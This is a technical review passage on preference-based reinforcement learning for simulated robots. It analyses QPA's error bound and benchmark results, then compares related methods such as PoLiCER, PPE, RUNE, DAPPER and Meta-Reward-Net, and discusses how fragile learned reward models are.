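Hu and colleagues support the method with a bound on the error of the learner's Q-function. They offer it as an intuition and do not try to make it tight. Let $\|f\|$ be the average of $|f(s,a)|$ over the current policy's visitation distribution $d_\pi$. Let $Q_{r^*}$ be the policy's true future reward, $Q_{\hat r}$ its future reward according to the reward model, and $\hat Q$ the estimate of $Q_{\hat r}$ that the learner actually has. The bound assumes that

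$$\|r^*-\hat r\|\le\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|Q_{\hat r}-\hat Q\|\le\alpha.$$

So $\epsilon$ limits the reward model's average error per step, and $\alpha$ limits the average error from imperfect Q-function training.

A Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the next step. The difference $\Delta=Q_{r^*}-Q_{\hat r}$ therefore follows the same pattern:

$$\Delta(s,a)=r^*(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big].$$

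Taking absolute values and averaging over $d_\pi$ gives $\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon+\gamma\|\Delta\|$, which rearranges to $\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Adding the training error gives

$$\|Q_{r^*}-\hat Q\|\le\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound multiplies the reward error by 100. If the reward model is wrong by 0.05 per step on average and the Q-function's training error is 2, the total error is at most 5 + 2 = 7. A Walker that earns 0.8 per step has Q-values of about 80, so the error is at most about 9% of the Q-value.

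The case for recent queries is that $\epsilon$ only includes errors in the states and actions that the policy visits. A reward model that is wrong by 0.02 there and by 0.5 everywhere else contributes 2 to the bound. A model that is wrong by 0.1 everywhere contributes 10, although it may be far more accurate over the whole space. The $\alpha$ term is similarly a reason to train the Q-function on recent experience.

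Preference labels alone can't make $\epsilon$ small, however, because a reward model has no natural zero. If the learned reward is exactly 0.05 too high at every step, every Q-value in a task that never ends is 5 too high, and the bound holds with equality. The assumption about $\epsilon$ therefore only makes sense after shifting the learned reward to the same zero as the true one. If the teacher never errs, the scale needs fixing too, because multiplying the true reward by ten would not change any of the teacher's answers.

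The step from $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',a')]$ to $\|\Delta\|$ in the proof also assumes, without stating it, that the next state and action have the same distribution as the current ones. This is true if $d_\pi$ stays unchanged when the policy takes one more step, as it does for a robot that has settled into a regular gait. It is generally false for the discounted visitation distribution, which gives extra weight to the start of an episode.

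Suppose a robot always follows the same path, never returns to a state, and has a reward model that is wrong only at the 500th step, by an amount $e$. Discounted visits give that step a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{499}$, so $\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\gamma^{499}e$. Each step back from the 500th multiplies the Q-value's error by $\gamma$ and divides the step's weight by $\gamma$, so each of the first 500 steps contributes $\epsilon$ to the average error. The total is $500\epsilon$, which exceeds the bound of $100\epsilon$.

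If every step of the episode counts equally instead, the average error in this example is about $99\epsilon$ and the bound holds. QPA draws its queries from whole recent episodes, which is closer to this case. The flaw barely weakens the intuition, but the bound needs a definition of $d_\pi$ that makes the proof valid.

A larger limitation is that the bound concerns the evaluation of the current policy, whereas learning requires finding a better one. Suppose that in some state the policy takes action $a$ 99% of the time and action $b$ 1% of the time. If the reward model overrates $b$ by 1 and is otherwise correct, the average error in that state is only 0.01. But whether the policy switches to $b$ depends on how the two actions compare, and an error of 1 can easily reverse that comparison. A small $\epsilon$ for the current policy therefore doesn't guarantee a small $\epsilon$ for the next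 one. QPA addresses this by requesting new labels after the policy changes, which works only until the label budget runs out.

### How much better the policies become

Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and SURF on six tasks with simulated walking or standing robots and three with a robot arm. All the methods received the same number of labels at the same intervals, and a perfect scripted teacher answered every query. The table gives means and standard deviations over the final evaluations of five runs. The figures for the arm are success rates in per cent, and the others are returns with a maximum of 1,000. The last column shows results for soft actor-critic trained on the true reward.

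| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker, walk | 150 | 571 ± 168 | 830 ± 38 | 862 ± 128 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker, run | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 400 ± 144 | 468 ± 153 | 832 ± 22 |
| Cheetah, run | 60 | 301 ± 144 | 379 ± 256 | 529 ± 59 | 812 ± 60 |
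| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Cheetah, run | 140 | 499 ± 204 | 591 ± 62 | 648 ± 65 | 812 ± 60 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 ± 20 |
| Quadruped, run | 600 | 167 ± 149 | 342 ± 103 | 404 ± 100 | 660 ± 129 |
| Quadruped, run | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 660 ± 129 |
| Humanoid, stand | 5,000 | 28 ± 44 | 45 ± 78 | 79 ± 89 | 503 ± 86 |
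| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 ± 86 |
| Arm, unlock door | 2,000 | 74 ± 38 | 51 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 | 100 ± 0 |
| Arm, open drawer | 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 | 92 ± 17 |
| Arm, open door | 3,000 | 80 ± 40 | 50 ± 42 | 84 ± 15 | 100 ± 0 |

The clearest gain is on the task of making the Walker walk. With 100 labels, QPA more than doubles PEBBLE's return and reaches 85% of the return from training on the true reward. If the standard deviations mostly reflect differences between runs, QPA's lead over PEBBLE is more than four times its standard error, and its lead over SURF is about twice its standard error. With 150 labels, QPA and SURF are too close to tell which is better.

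QPA has the highest average in every row. Many of the individual differences could easily be due to chance, but if QPA and PEBBLE were equally good, QPA would come out ahead on all nine tasks only about once in 500 comparisons.

How many labels this saves depends on the task. On the Walker, QPA scores 672 with 60 labels and PEBBLE scores 571 with 150, which suggests a saving of at least 60%, although the gap is only about as large as its standard error. The saving is similar on the Cheetah, where QPA scores 529 with 60 labels and PEBBLE scores 499 with 140. On the running quadruped, QPA with 600 labels roughly equals PEBBLE with 1,000, a saving of 40%.

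The Humanoid shows how limited the method can be. With 5,000 labels, QPA nearly triples PEBBLE's return, but its return of 79 is only 16% of that from training on the true reward. PEBBLE with 10,000 labels does almost five times as well as QPA with 5,000. Queries about recent behaviour can't easily help a policy that has not yet done anything like standing, because all its recent behaviour is poor. With 10,000 labels, QPA's return comes close to that from the true reward and varies much less between runs than PEBBLE's.

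The results for the robot arm are weak evidence. QPA's average success rate is only five to seven percentage points above PEBBLE's, and most of the standard deviations are around 40 points. QPA also used longer stores of recent behaviour for these tasks, with 30 episodes for unlocking the door and opening the drawer, and 60 for opening the door. Sixty episodes is fairly close to PEBBLE's 100, so the door-opening task hardly tests the idea of asking only about the current policy.

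On the quadruped, QPA at first learned faster than soft actor-critic with the true reward, then levelled off once the labels stopped. Hu and colleagues therefore ran another test with a larger total label budget, in which the teacher kept answering throughout training. In this test, QPA often learned faster than soft actor-critic with the true reward, and on the running quadruped it also achieved a higher return.

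The scripted teacher bases its answers on the true reward, but Hu and colleagues suggest that the learned reward also contains information about the longer term. Each label compares totals over 50 steps, so the reward model can learn to credit a movement that leads to good steps shortly afterwards. This gives the policy an earlier signal than the true reward does. The longer-term information would also explain the stricter penalty for detours in the navigation task.

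### Which part of QPA helps?

The main table can't show how much the choice of queries matters, because QPA also changes the training batches, the cropping and the number of reward models. To separate some of these effects, Hu and colleagues added the components to PEBBLE one at a time.

Adding only policy-aligned sampling to PEBBLE considerably improved final performance on the walking Walker, the running Walker and the Cheetah. This is the most direct support for the diagnosis, because the improvement can't come from cropping or from the changed training batches.

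Changing the training batches without changing the queries gave only a slight improvement, and only on some tasks. But QPA, which also uses recent queries, performed worse when Hu and colleagues removed only the extra recent experience from its batches. Raising the share of this experience in each batch from 50% to 80% made little difference. One plausible reason the two changes work well together is that recent labels make the reward model accurate in a small region, and the policy benefits only after the Q-function has trained enough on that region.

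Cropping was the least reliable component, improving performance on most tasks but not all. Hu and colleagues tried 0, 10, 20 and 100 copies per label. QPA performed well with all of them, but more copies did not always help, and 20 was usually a good choice.

Hu and colleagues also tried drawing queries from the latest 5, 10 or 50 episodes. On the running quadruped, using 50 episodes removed the improvement, as the diagnosis predicts if half the candidates come from policies much older than the current one. But using only five episodes wasn't always best. They suggest that two segments from so few episodes are more likely to look alike, which makes the answer less informative. In a separate test that kept the rest of QPA unchanged, drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer also reduced performance.

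Because the queries are so narrow, the learner depends on its policy to find new behaviour. Soft actor-critic's reward for randomness helps it do so, and removing this reward from QPA showed that it is important to the method's performance.

These tests make it fairly likely that recent queries are a real cause of the gain, at least on the simulated walking robots. They don't show how much of the 414-point lead on the Walker comes from the queries rather than from the components QPA combines with them, or whether random choice is the best way to pick pairs within the latest ten episodes. Using a single reward model reduces the compute QPA needs, but an ensemble could still be used to find informative pairs within those episodes.

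### A trial with 100 human labels

Hu and colleagues also tested QPA and PEBBLE on the Cheetah with 100 human labels for training. Two of them did the labelling, so the preferences may have been inconsistent. QPA again learned notably more than PEBBLE from the same number of labels.

This is encouraging, but the labellers had designed one of the two methods and knew what a good result would look like. A stronger test would use outside raters who don't know which method produced the segments. The labellers could also skip any pair that they found hard to judge, and skipped pairs didn't count towards the 100. A person still has to watch a pair before skipping it, so the count may leave out some of the human time spent. Recent segments tend to resemble one another, so QPA might lead to more skipping than PEBBLE.

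The trial also showed a benefit of human judgement that the scripted teacher can't provide. The Cheetah's true reward depends only on its forward speed, so the scripted teacher preferred a segment in which the robot lay down but still slid forward over one in which it stood still. A person who wants it to run would usually choose the opposite. The robot trained on human labels moved more naturally than the one trained on scripted labels, which was often more aggressive and sometimes rolled over.

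## What goes wrong when queries stay close to the current policy?

QPA makes the reward model accurate in a small region around what the robot does now. As the robot learns, it leaves that region, but the old labels still describe what it used to do. The two segments in a query may also be too alike for a person to choose between them. If someone later trains a new policy on the finished reward model, that policy will start far from the behaviour that people judged.

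### Early labels can hold the reward model back

Suppose the Walker's first queries all show it scrabbling on the floor, and the person keeps choosing the segment with the higher torso. After ten such labels, the reward model may give a crouch almost its maximum score. That score is reasonable at this stage, but it has to change once the robot can stand.

Ordinary training makes this correction difficult. After each round of queries, the learner trains the same networks again on all the labels it has. With ten rounds of ten queries, the Walker's first labels are used in ten rounds of training and its last labels in only one. The function that limits each step's reward to between −1 and 1, usually the hyperbolic tangent, slows the correction further. The hyperbolic tangent's slope at an output of $u$ is $1-u^2$. At a score of 0.99 the slope is about 0.02, so a label that contradicts this score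 changes the network only about 2% as strongly as it would at a score of zero.

The Q-function then adds up the error over future steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that crouches forever for a predicted reward of 0.99 per step has a Q-value of 99, out of a maximum of 100. If crouching should earn only 0.3 per step, its Q-value should be 30, so the learner overestimates it by 69. Even perfect walking could look only about 1% better than crouching.

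*Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes this kind of overestimation to overly local guidance, which lets the model overfit to early feedback. Its method, PoLiCER, still keeps queries close to the current policy. But while QPA accepts any segment from the latest ten episodes, PoLiCER selects segments by how likely the current policy is to take the recorded actions. It can therefore accept an old segment, or reject a recent one if the policy has just changed.

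To correct the overestimation, PoLiCER selectively resets the reward estimator and the Q-function that depends on it, based on the output of the critic (the network that computes the Q-function). The critic's output is a sensible signal to use because small errors at each step add up to large ones there. A reset requires no additional human feedback, since the new network trains on all the stored labels together. It does make training less stable, because many reward functions fit 100 labels and the new network may learn a different one from its predecessor, which the policy then has to adapt to.

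PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing methods on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. This result supports combining likelihood sampling with resets, but it is weaker evidence for the diagnosis. Resetting a network can restore its ability to learn regardless of what impaired it, so resets might help just as much when queries are widely spread.

### The next policy leaves the labelled region

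A reward model can fit all its labels well and still mislead the next policy update. *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were reliable on behaviour that resembled their labelled data but failed on unfamiliar behaviour that the policy discovered while exploring. Failures on behaviour closest to the current policy do the most damage because the policy is about to produce that behaviour.

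A short calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the reward model's average error per step under the current policy and $\epsilon_{\pi'}$ its average error under the next one. If the error never exceeds $B$, and a fraction $\delta$ of the visits moves to other states and actions, then

$$\epsilon_{\pi'}\le \epsilon_\pi+B\delta.$$

Suppose the average error is currently 0.02, the largest error is 1, and an update moves 5% of the visits. The average error can then rise to 0.07, more than three times its old value. This worst case is more likely than it sounds, because the policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores too highly.

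Zhu and colleagues propose Proximal Policy Exploration (PPE), which has two parts. The first pushes the policy to explore behaviour that is close to its current behaviour but rare in the data. The second selects a mix of queries, some similar to the reward model's training data and some different from it. The similar queries keep the reward model accurate on the policy's current behaviour, and the different ones extend the labels to behaviour the policy might adopt next. They report that, on continuous control tasks, PPE made better use of both human labels and simulated experience than the methods they compared it with.

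### Do wider queries help or hurt?

PPE's result seems to conflict with the finding that QPA performed worse when 20% or 50% of its queries came from the whole replay buffer. Hu and colleagues argue that such queries find high-reward behaviour only by chance and often waste the label.

The two experiments broadened the queries in different ways. Hu and colleagues added behaviour from earlier in training. On the Walker task, the buffer holds nearly 200 episodes by the tenth round of queries, so only about 5% of a uniform draw comes from the latest ten episodes. PPE looks near the current policy for behaviour unlike the labelled data. The table illustrates both approaches for a Walker that has learned to shuffle.

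| Behaviour | Near the current policy? | Already labelled? | Which queries include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling as it does now | Yes | Yes | QPA's, and the familiar part of PPE's |
| Taking a slightly longer stride | Yes | No | The unfamiliar part of PPE's |
| Crawling, as it did early on | No | Often | QPA's when widened to the whole buffer |
| Turning a somersault, which it has never done | No | No | None |

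A label on the longer stride can affect the next update, but another label on crawling probably can't. The results are therefore compatible, and PPE looks more like an amendment to QPA than an alternative to it. *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, another paper on PPE, describes the algorithm as concentrating on regions near the policy and using policy-aligned queries.

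This reconciliation depends on how the two groups define their terms, so a direct test would be more convincing. The test would replace the same share of QPA's queries with old behaviour in one run and with newly explored behaviour near the policy in another. If the explanation is right, the first change should lower performance and the second should raise it.

### Exploring with the policy instead of the queries

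A query can only show something the robot has already done. If the Walker has never taken a long stride, no query can show one, however queries are chosen. Hu and colleagues therefore treat exploration by the policy separately from exploration in the choice of queries. In QPA, soft actor-critic's reward for randomness makes the policy explore, so removing that reward hurt performance.

Randomness explores without regard to what people have said. RUNE, a method by Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, directs the policy towards behaviour that the reward models disagree about. It trains an ensemble of three and gives the policy the reward

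$$r_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t)+\beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0(1-\rho)^t,$$

where $\hat r_{\text{mean}}$ and $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the three predictions. The weight $\beta_t$ shrinks at the rate $\rho$, so the policy explores less as training goes on.

For example, suppose the three models score a familiar shuffle at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, and a new stride at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The shuffle has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and the stride has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.36. With $\beta_t=0.5$, the stride receives a reward of 0.58 and the shuffle 0.52, so the policy tries the stride. Once $\beta_t$ falls below about 0.32, the shuffle receives the higher reward. By then a person may have answered a query that included the stride, which would have moved the three predictions closer together.

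PEBBLE can select queries by ensemble disagreement, but only from recorded segments. RUNE uses a similar measure to decide what the robot does next, which changes the segments available for later queries.

Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE on robot-arm tasks with a perfect scripted teacher. The table gives success rates over five runs.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
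| Open drawer | 10,000 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Open drawer | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep object into hole | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Sweep object into hole | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
| Unlock door | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Unlock door | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Open door | 4,000 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Open door | 2,000 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

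On all four tasks, RUNE with half the labels did at least as well as PEBBLE with all of them. But the differences may come from very few runs. If four runs always succeed and one never does, the result is exactly 0.80 ± 0.40, so one more successful run could explain the gain on the sweeping task with 10,000 labels.

The policy also learned faster with RUNE than with three exploration bonuses that ignore human preferences. One rewarded the policy for visiting varied states, and the other two rewarded it for reaching states where a model of the robot's movements was wrong or uncertain. This suggests that the reward models' disagreement helped direct the exploration.

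*SENIOR* (2025) uses preferences to guide exploration more directly. For each state, it estimates the density of nearby states in the preference data, $\hat f_{\mathcal P}$, and in the robot's experience, $\hat f_{\mathcal E}$. The exploration bonus grows with the ratio $\hat f_{\mathcal P}/\hat f_{\mathcal E}$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A posture with densities of 0.2 and 0.05 has a ratio of 4, while one with densities of 0.2 and 0.4 has a ratio of 0.5. The policy therefore returns to states that people liked but it rarely visits. RUNE would instead send it to states that people haven't clearly judged yet.

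Neither bonus can make the robot reach a distant state that it never comes near. *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2024) argues that exploring by reward uncertainty does not guarantee deep exploration in long tasks with many possible states. For example, a robot arm that must find a key before opening a door might resolve its uncertainty about everything near its starting position and never touch the key.

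A learner that works from a fixed set of recordings can't explore with its policy, so it can explore only by choosing which recordings to ask about. *OPRIDE* (2026) studies this setting and criticises selection by disagreement as an inefficient way to find the best policy. Hu and colleagues make a similar criticism for learners that collect their own data.

### Segments too alike to compare

Once a policy has settled into a gait, its steps look alike, so two segments from the same episode can be hard to compare. If QPA draws both segments at random from its latest ten episodes, one pair in ten comes from a single episode. With five episodes, it is one in five, which may partly explain why the smallest store was not always the best. Tests with perfect scripted teachers hide this problem because those teachers can rank any pair, however similar.

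In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) address this problem by comparing different policies. They use the term "preference discriminability" for how easy it is to choose between two behaviours. Each round of their method has three steps.

1. The learner trains a new policy from scratch on the reward $r=0.4\,R^H+0.6\,R^D$. $R^H$ is the usual reward model, fitted to human preferences. $R^D$ comes from a second network, the discriminator, and is the average predicted probability that a person could choose between the new policy and each earlier one.

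2. The learner adds the new policy to a library and asks ten queries, each of which compares it with an earlier policy. The person can prefer either one or say that they can't decide.

3. The learner fits the reward model to the clear answers. It fits the discriminator to whether the person could decide, and restarts this network from scratch each round so that it doesn't overfit to earlier policies. PoLiCER's resets are meant to prevent the same kind of overfitting in the reward model.

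Starting from scratch matters because a policy that continues from the last one tends to repeat the same behavior. It also takes many simulated steps, about 4.9 million per round of ten queries, compared with 20,000 for Hu and colleagues' Walker.

Kadokawa and colleagues first measured when people can choose. Five participants watched a reference video of a four-legged robot and two candidate videos, and picked the candidate closer to the reference in body height and tilt. Each answered 105 queries. The distance of a behaviour $\tau$ from the reference was

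$$d(\tau)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big|f_k(\tau)-f_k^*\big|,$$

where $f_k(\tau)$ is one of $n$ features, such as height, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $f_k^*$ is its target. The discriminability of a pair is the difference between its two distances.

Suppose the target is a level body at 45 cm, with heights ranging over 40 cm and tilts over 20 degrees. A robot at 45 cm that tilts by 4 degrees has a distance of 0.14 from the target, and one at 61 cm that tilts by 8 degrees has a distance of 0.57. Their discriminability is the difference, 0.42. A level robot at 37 cm also has a distance of 0.14, so its discriminability from the first robot is zero, although the two look quite different. People may find it hard to choose between two equally good options even when they can clearly see the difference.

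Participants couldn't decide in about 60% of cases at the smallest differences, but they could always decide when the difference was above 0.4. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difference, and always right above 0.3.

The training experiments used a scripted teacher that declined to choose when the difference was below 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. The robot had to learn the target height and tilt within 2,000 queries. DAPPER needed the fewest queries at every threshold. At 0.4, it needed less than a third as many as the same method without $R^D$, and the methods that compared segments from a single policy failed to reach the target. Kadokawa and colleagues estimate that DAPPER needed about a tenth as many queries as earlier methods, although it still needed hundreds.

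Easier choices explain only part of this gain. DAPPER still beat the single-policy baseline when the threshold was zero and the teacher answered every query, which suggests that training each policy from scratch also helps. A variant that pushed each policy as far as possible from its predecessors produced plenty of clear choices but converged more slowly. When the threshold rose well beyond the human range, DAPPER failed too.

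The discriminator also seems to have very little effect on which queries are picked. DAPPER chooses an earlier policy with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha D}$, where $D$ is the predicted chance that a person could decide. With the published setting of $\alpha=0.001$, the policy with the highest $D$ is at most 0.1% more likely to be chosen than the one with the lowest. If the code follows this formula, the choice is almost uniformly random, and nearly all of the discriminator's effect comes through $R^D$.

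Two aspects of the experiment probably favoured DAPPER. The reward model received the same features that the scripted teacher used to judge, so it didn't have to learn that height and tilt mattered. It also wasn't trained on undecided answers, or ties, although Lee and colleagues found that these can be informative. A single-policy learner that trained on its ties might have wasted fewer queries.

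A test with imperfect labels provides stronger evidence. Kadokawa and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 queries and replaced the scripted teacher with OpenAI's GPT-5, which compared still frames from the videos.

| | DAPPER | Single-policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided answers | 24% | 47% |
| Accuracy of labels | 85% | 62% |
| Lowest distance from the target | 0.005 | 0.318 |

The labeller was the same in both columns, so the difference in accuracy comes from the queries. Clearer pairs gave the learner more and better labels.

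Every DAPPER query compares the newest policy with an old one, so the answer shows whether the latest change was an improvement. The wide queries that harmed QPA were drawn from the whole buffer, so both segments could be old. *PB²* gets variety without relying on old behaviour. It trains several policies at once, one that only maximises the learned reward and others that add variety, and takes its queries from the recent behaviour of all of them.

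### Reward models that cannot train a new policy

Most studies judge a reward model by the policy that trained alongside it. This can be misleading, as Ibarz and colleagues found when their frozen reward models often failed to train new agents on Atari games. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied what makes such failures better or worse. After the original policy, which they called the sampler, had finished training, they froze the reward model, used it to train a randomly initialised relearner, and measured the relearner's true return.

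Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, another version of the Cheetah, and 2,000 comparisons spread over 50 rounds. They varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds, from 20,000 steps per round (1 million in total) to 160,000 (8 million in total). Each setting had ten samplers, with five relearners per sampler.

Training the policy that generated the segments for longer improved its own performance, but new policies trained from scratch on the resulting reward model did worse. With 8 million steps, most of the labelled segments showed good running, while with 1 million they ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model fitted good running too closely and had too few labels on how to reach it. The original policy could already run well, so this gap didn't affect it, but a new policy starts in states that people had hardly compared.

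The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiment changed the sampler's training, which affected the labels only indirectly. A stronger test would keep the sampler fixed, vary the share of labels on poor behaviour, and train relearners on each version. Longer training did not significantly harm the relearners in a 10-by-10 grid world where the agent had to reach one corner. The learned reward drifted further from the true one after 400,000 steps, but the relearners still found the corner.

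A second grid world shows how unlabelled states can cause the failure. It has an inside and an outside room joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The sampler rarely goes outside, so the labels hardly constrain the reward there, and a neural network may give some outside cell a very high score by accident. The sampler never finds that cell, but a relearner may go straight to it.

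With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, and some got almost no reward. When the outputs of five networks were averaged, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers hardly changed. Averaging helps because the networks tend to make different mistakes in states without labels. If one network gives an outside cell a false score of 12 and the other four give it 2, the average is 4, so the cell no longer looks better than an inside cell worth 10.

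*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found a related problem in reward models trained directly on the true reward, without preference labels, using transitions from an expert policy. In one grid world, the learned reward closely matched the true reward on the expert's transitions but computed something different. In a changed environment, an agent optimising the learned reward would have gone to an object that destroyed the goal, and earned a true return of zero. Better labels on the expert's behaviour could not have fixed this, because the model already fitted that behaviour almost perfectly.

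These findings matter for QPA because it combines narrow queries with a single reward network. Hu and colleagues tested only the policies that trained alongside their reward models, so their results don't show whether a new policy could learn from those models. Early queries show clumsy behaviour, which should help a new policy somewhat. On the Walker, QPA also collects labels every 20,000 steps, the same interval as in the HalfCheetah setting where new policies learned best, though the robots and training procedures differ.

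Whether fragility is a failure depends on what the reward model is for. If the aim is one working policy in one environment, the engineer can keep the policy and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a method has at most learned a policy from preferences, and that researchers shouldn't claim it has learned a reward function.

DAPPER offers some protection because it trains a new policy on the reward model in every round. If that policy learns bad behaviour from errors in the reward model, the behaviour appears in the next ten queries and people can mark it down. However, DAPPER's robot has built-in constraints on speed, turning and collisions, and each new policy learns the basics of walking from these, whatever the reward model has learned. Other methods can test for the problem by training a relearner at the end, which takes more computation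 but no further human labels.

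## How can the policy's values enter the reward model's training loss?

Even with well-chosen queries, many reward functions can fit the labels, and the usual preference loss chooses among them without using the policy or the Q-function. Three methods add one or the other to the loss. This adds no information about what people want, but it can lead to a better choice of reward function. Meta-Reward-Net favours reward functions from which the Q-function learns to predict the labels. REBEL compares reward functions by how much reward the current policy collects under each. PbPO, designed for language models, favours reward functions under which the newest policy is little better than the previous one.

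### Judging a reward by the Q-function it produces

Meta-Reward-Net (MRN) starts from the idea that a good Q-function should agree with the human labels too. Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *Meta-Reward-Net* (2022), take the first state and action of each segment, $x_A$ and $x_B$, and turn their Q-values into a predicted preference:

$$P_Q(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{Q(x_A)}}{e^{Q(x_A)}+e^{Q(x_B)}}.$$

The cross-entropy between these predictions and the labels is the outer loss, $L_{\text{meta}}$. The Q-function trains on the learned reward, so its parameters $\theta$ depend on the reward model's parameters $\psi$. MRN therefore poses two nested problems:

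$$\min_\psi L_{\text{meta}}(\theta^*(\psi)),\qquad \theta^*(\psi)=\arg\min_\theta J_Q(\theta,\psi),$$

where $J_Q$ is the usual squared error between $Q(s,a)$ and its target $\hat r(s,a)+\gamma \bar V(s')$.

An exact solution would require retraining the Q-function after every small change to the reward. MRN instead takes one training step on a copy of the Q-function. For a single transition $t$ from the replay buffer, with next state $s'$, the step is

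$$\hat\theta=\theta-2\alpha\big(Q_\theta(t)-\hat r_\psi(t)-\gamma\bar V(s')\big)\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The value $\bar V$ comes from a separate, slowly changing network, so the reward parameters enter only through $\hat r_\psi(t)$. If the reward at $t$ rises by a small amount $\Delta$, the copy's parameters move by $2\alpha\Delta\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(t)$. The chain rule then gives

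$$\nabla_\psi L_{\text{meta}}=h(t)\,\nabla_\psi \hat r_\psi(t),\qquad h(t)=2\alpha\,\nabla_{\hat\theta}L_{\text{meta}}\cdot\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(t).$$

For one labelled pair with label $y$ (1 for A, 0 for B), writing out the outer gradient gives

$$h(t)=2\alpha\,(P_Q-y)\,\big[k(x_A,t)-k(x_B,t)\big],\qquad k(x,t)=\nabla_{\hat\theta} Q(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta Q(t).$$

The quantity $k(x,t)$ measures how strongly a training step that raises the Q-value at $t$ also raises it at $x$. Suppose the Q-function gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, and the person chooses A. Suppose also that a transition $t$, which no person has judged, has $k=0.9$ with the start of A and $k=0.2$ with the start of B. Then $h(t)=2\alpha\times(-0.27)\times 0.7\approx-0.38\alpha$. Because this gradient is negative, gradient descent raises the reward at $t$. If the person had chosen B, $h(t)$ would be about $+1.02\alpha$,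 and gradient descent would lower the reward at $t$.

MRN averages this gradient over a batch of transitions, uses it to update the reward model, discards the copy, and then updates the real Q-function with the corrected reward. MRN computes gradients at unlabelled transitions as well as at steps inside labelled segments, which are the only steps the ordinary preference loss uses.

### How much the single step leaves out

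The promise of a Q-based term was that it could use the environment data, such as which states lead to which. An exact solution of the inner problem would do so. For a fixed policy, the effect on $Q(x)$ of raising the reward at $t$ is

$$M(x,t)=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,\Pr(\text{the policy reaches } t \text{ exactly } k \text{ steps after } x),$$

and the derivative of the outer loss with respect to the reward at $t$ is $(P_Q-y)[M(x_A,t)-M(x_B,t)]$. Suppose the Walker always takes a certain stride 20 steps after the start of A and never takes it after the start of B. Then $M(x_A,t)=0.99^{20}\approx0.82$, and choosing A pushes up the reward of the stride with a force of about 0.22.

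MRN's single step replaces $M$ with $2\alpha k$, a much cruder quantity. If the Q-function were a table with a separate entry for every state and action, $k(x,t)$ would be 1 when $t = x$ and 0 otherwise. A label would then change only the reward of each segment's first step, and the stride would get no credit. A neural network does better because it shares parameters between states, and its earlier training on real transitions affects how it shares them. But the single step still doesn't follow the robot's movements forward in time.

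A Q-value differs from the expected return of a segment in two ways, although Liu and colleagues treat them as the same to justify the predicted preference. A Q-value covers the whole discounted future, and with a steady reward and $\gamma=0.99$ the first 50 steps make up only 39% of it. It also depends on what the current policy would do after the first action, while the person judged what an older policy did. If the Walker once tripped after a good start, the person may have rejected that segment because of the trip. MRN then lowers the Q-value of the good start, even if the current policy no longer trips there. Recent queries like QPA's should reduce this mismatch, but Liu and colleagues chose their queries by ensemble disagreement.

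These approximations are a good reason to keep the ordinary preference loss as well. MRN uses both losses, and Liu and colleagues argue that the reward model needs both.

### What MRN achieved

Liu and colleagues built MRN on PEBBLE and tested it with a perfect scripted teacher on nine tasks, with ten runs per task. They allowed 100 labels each for Walker, Cheetah, pressing a button and opening a window, 700 for the four-legged robot, 1,000 each for opening a door and opening a drawer, 4,000 for sweeping an object into a hole, and 10,000 for hammering. MRN clearly outperformed PEBBLE, SURF and an on-policy method overall, but all four methods fell short of training on the true reward.

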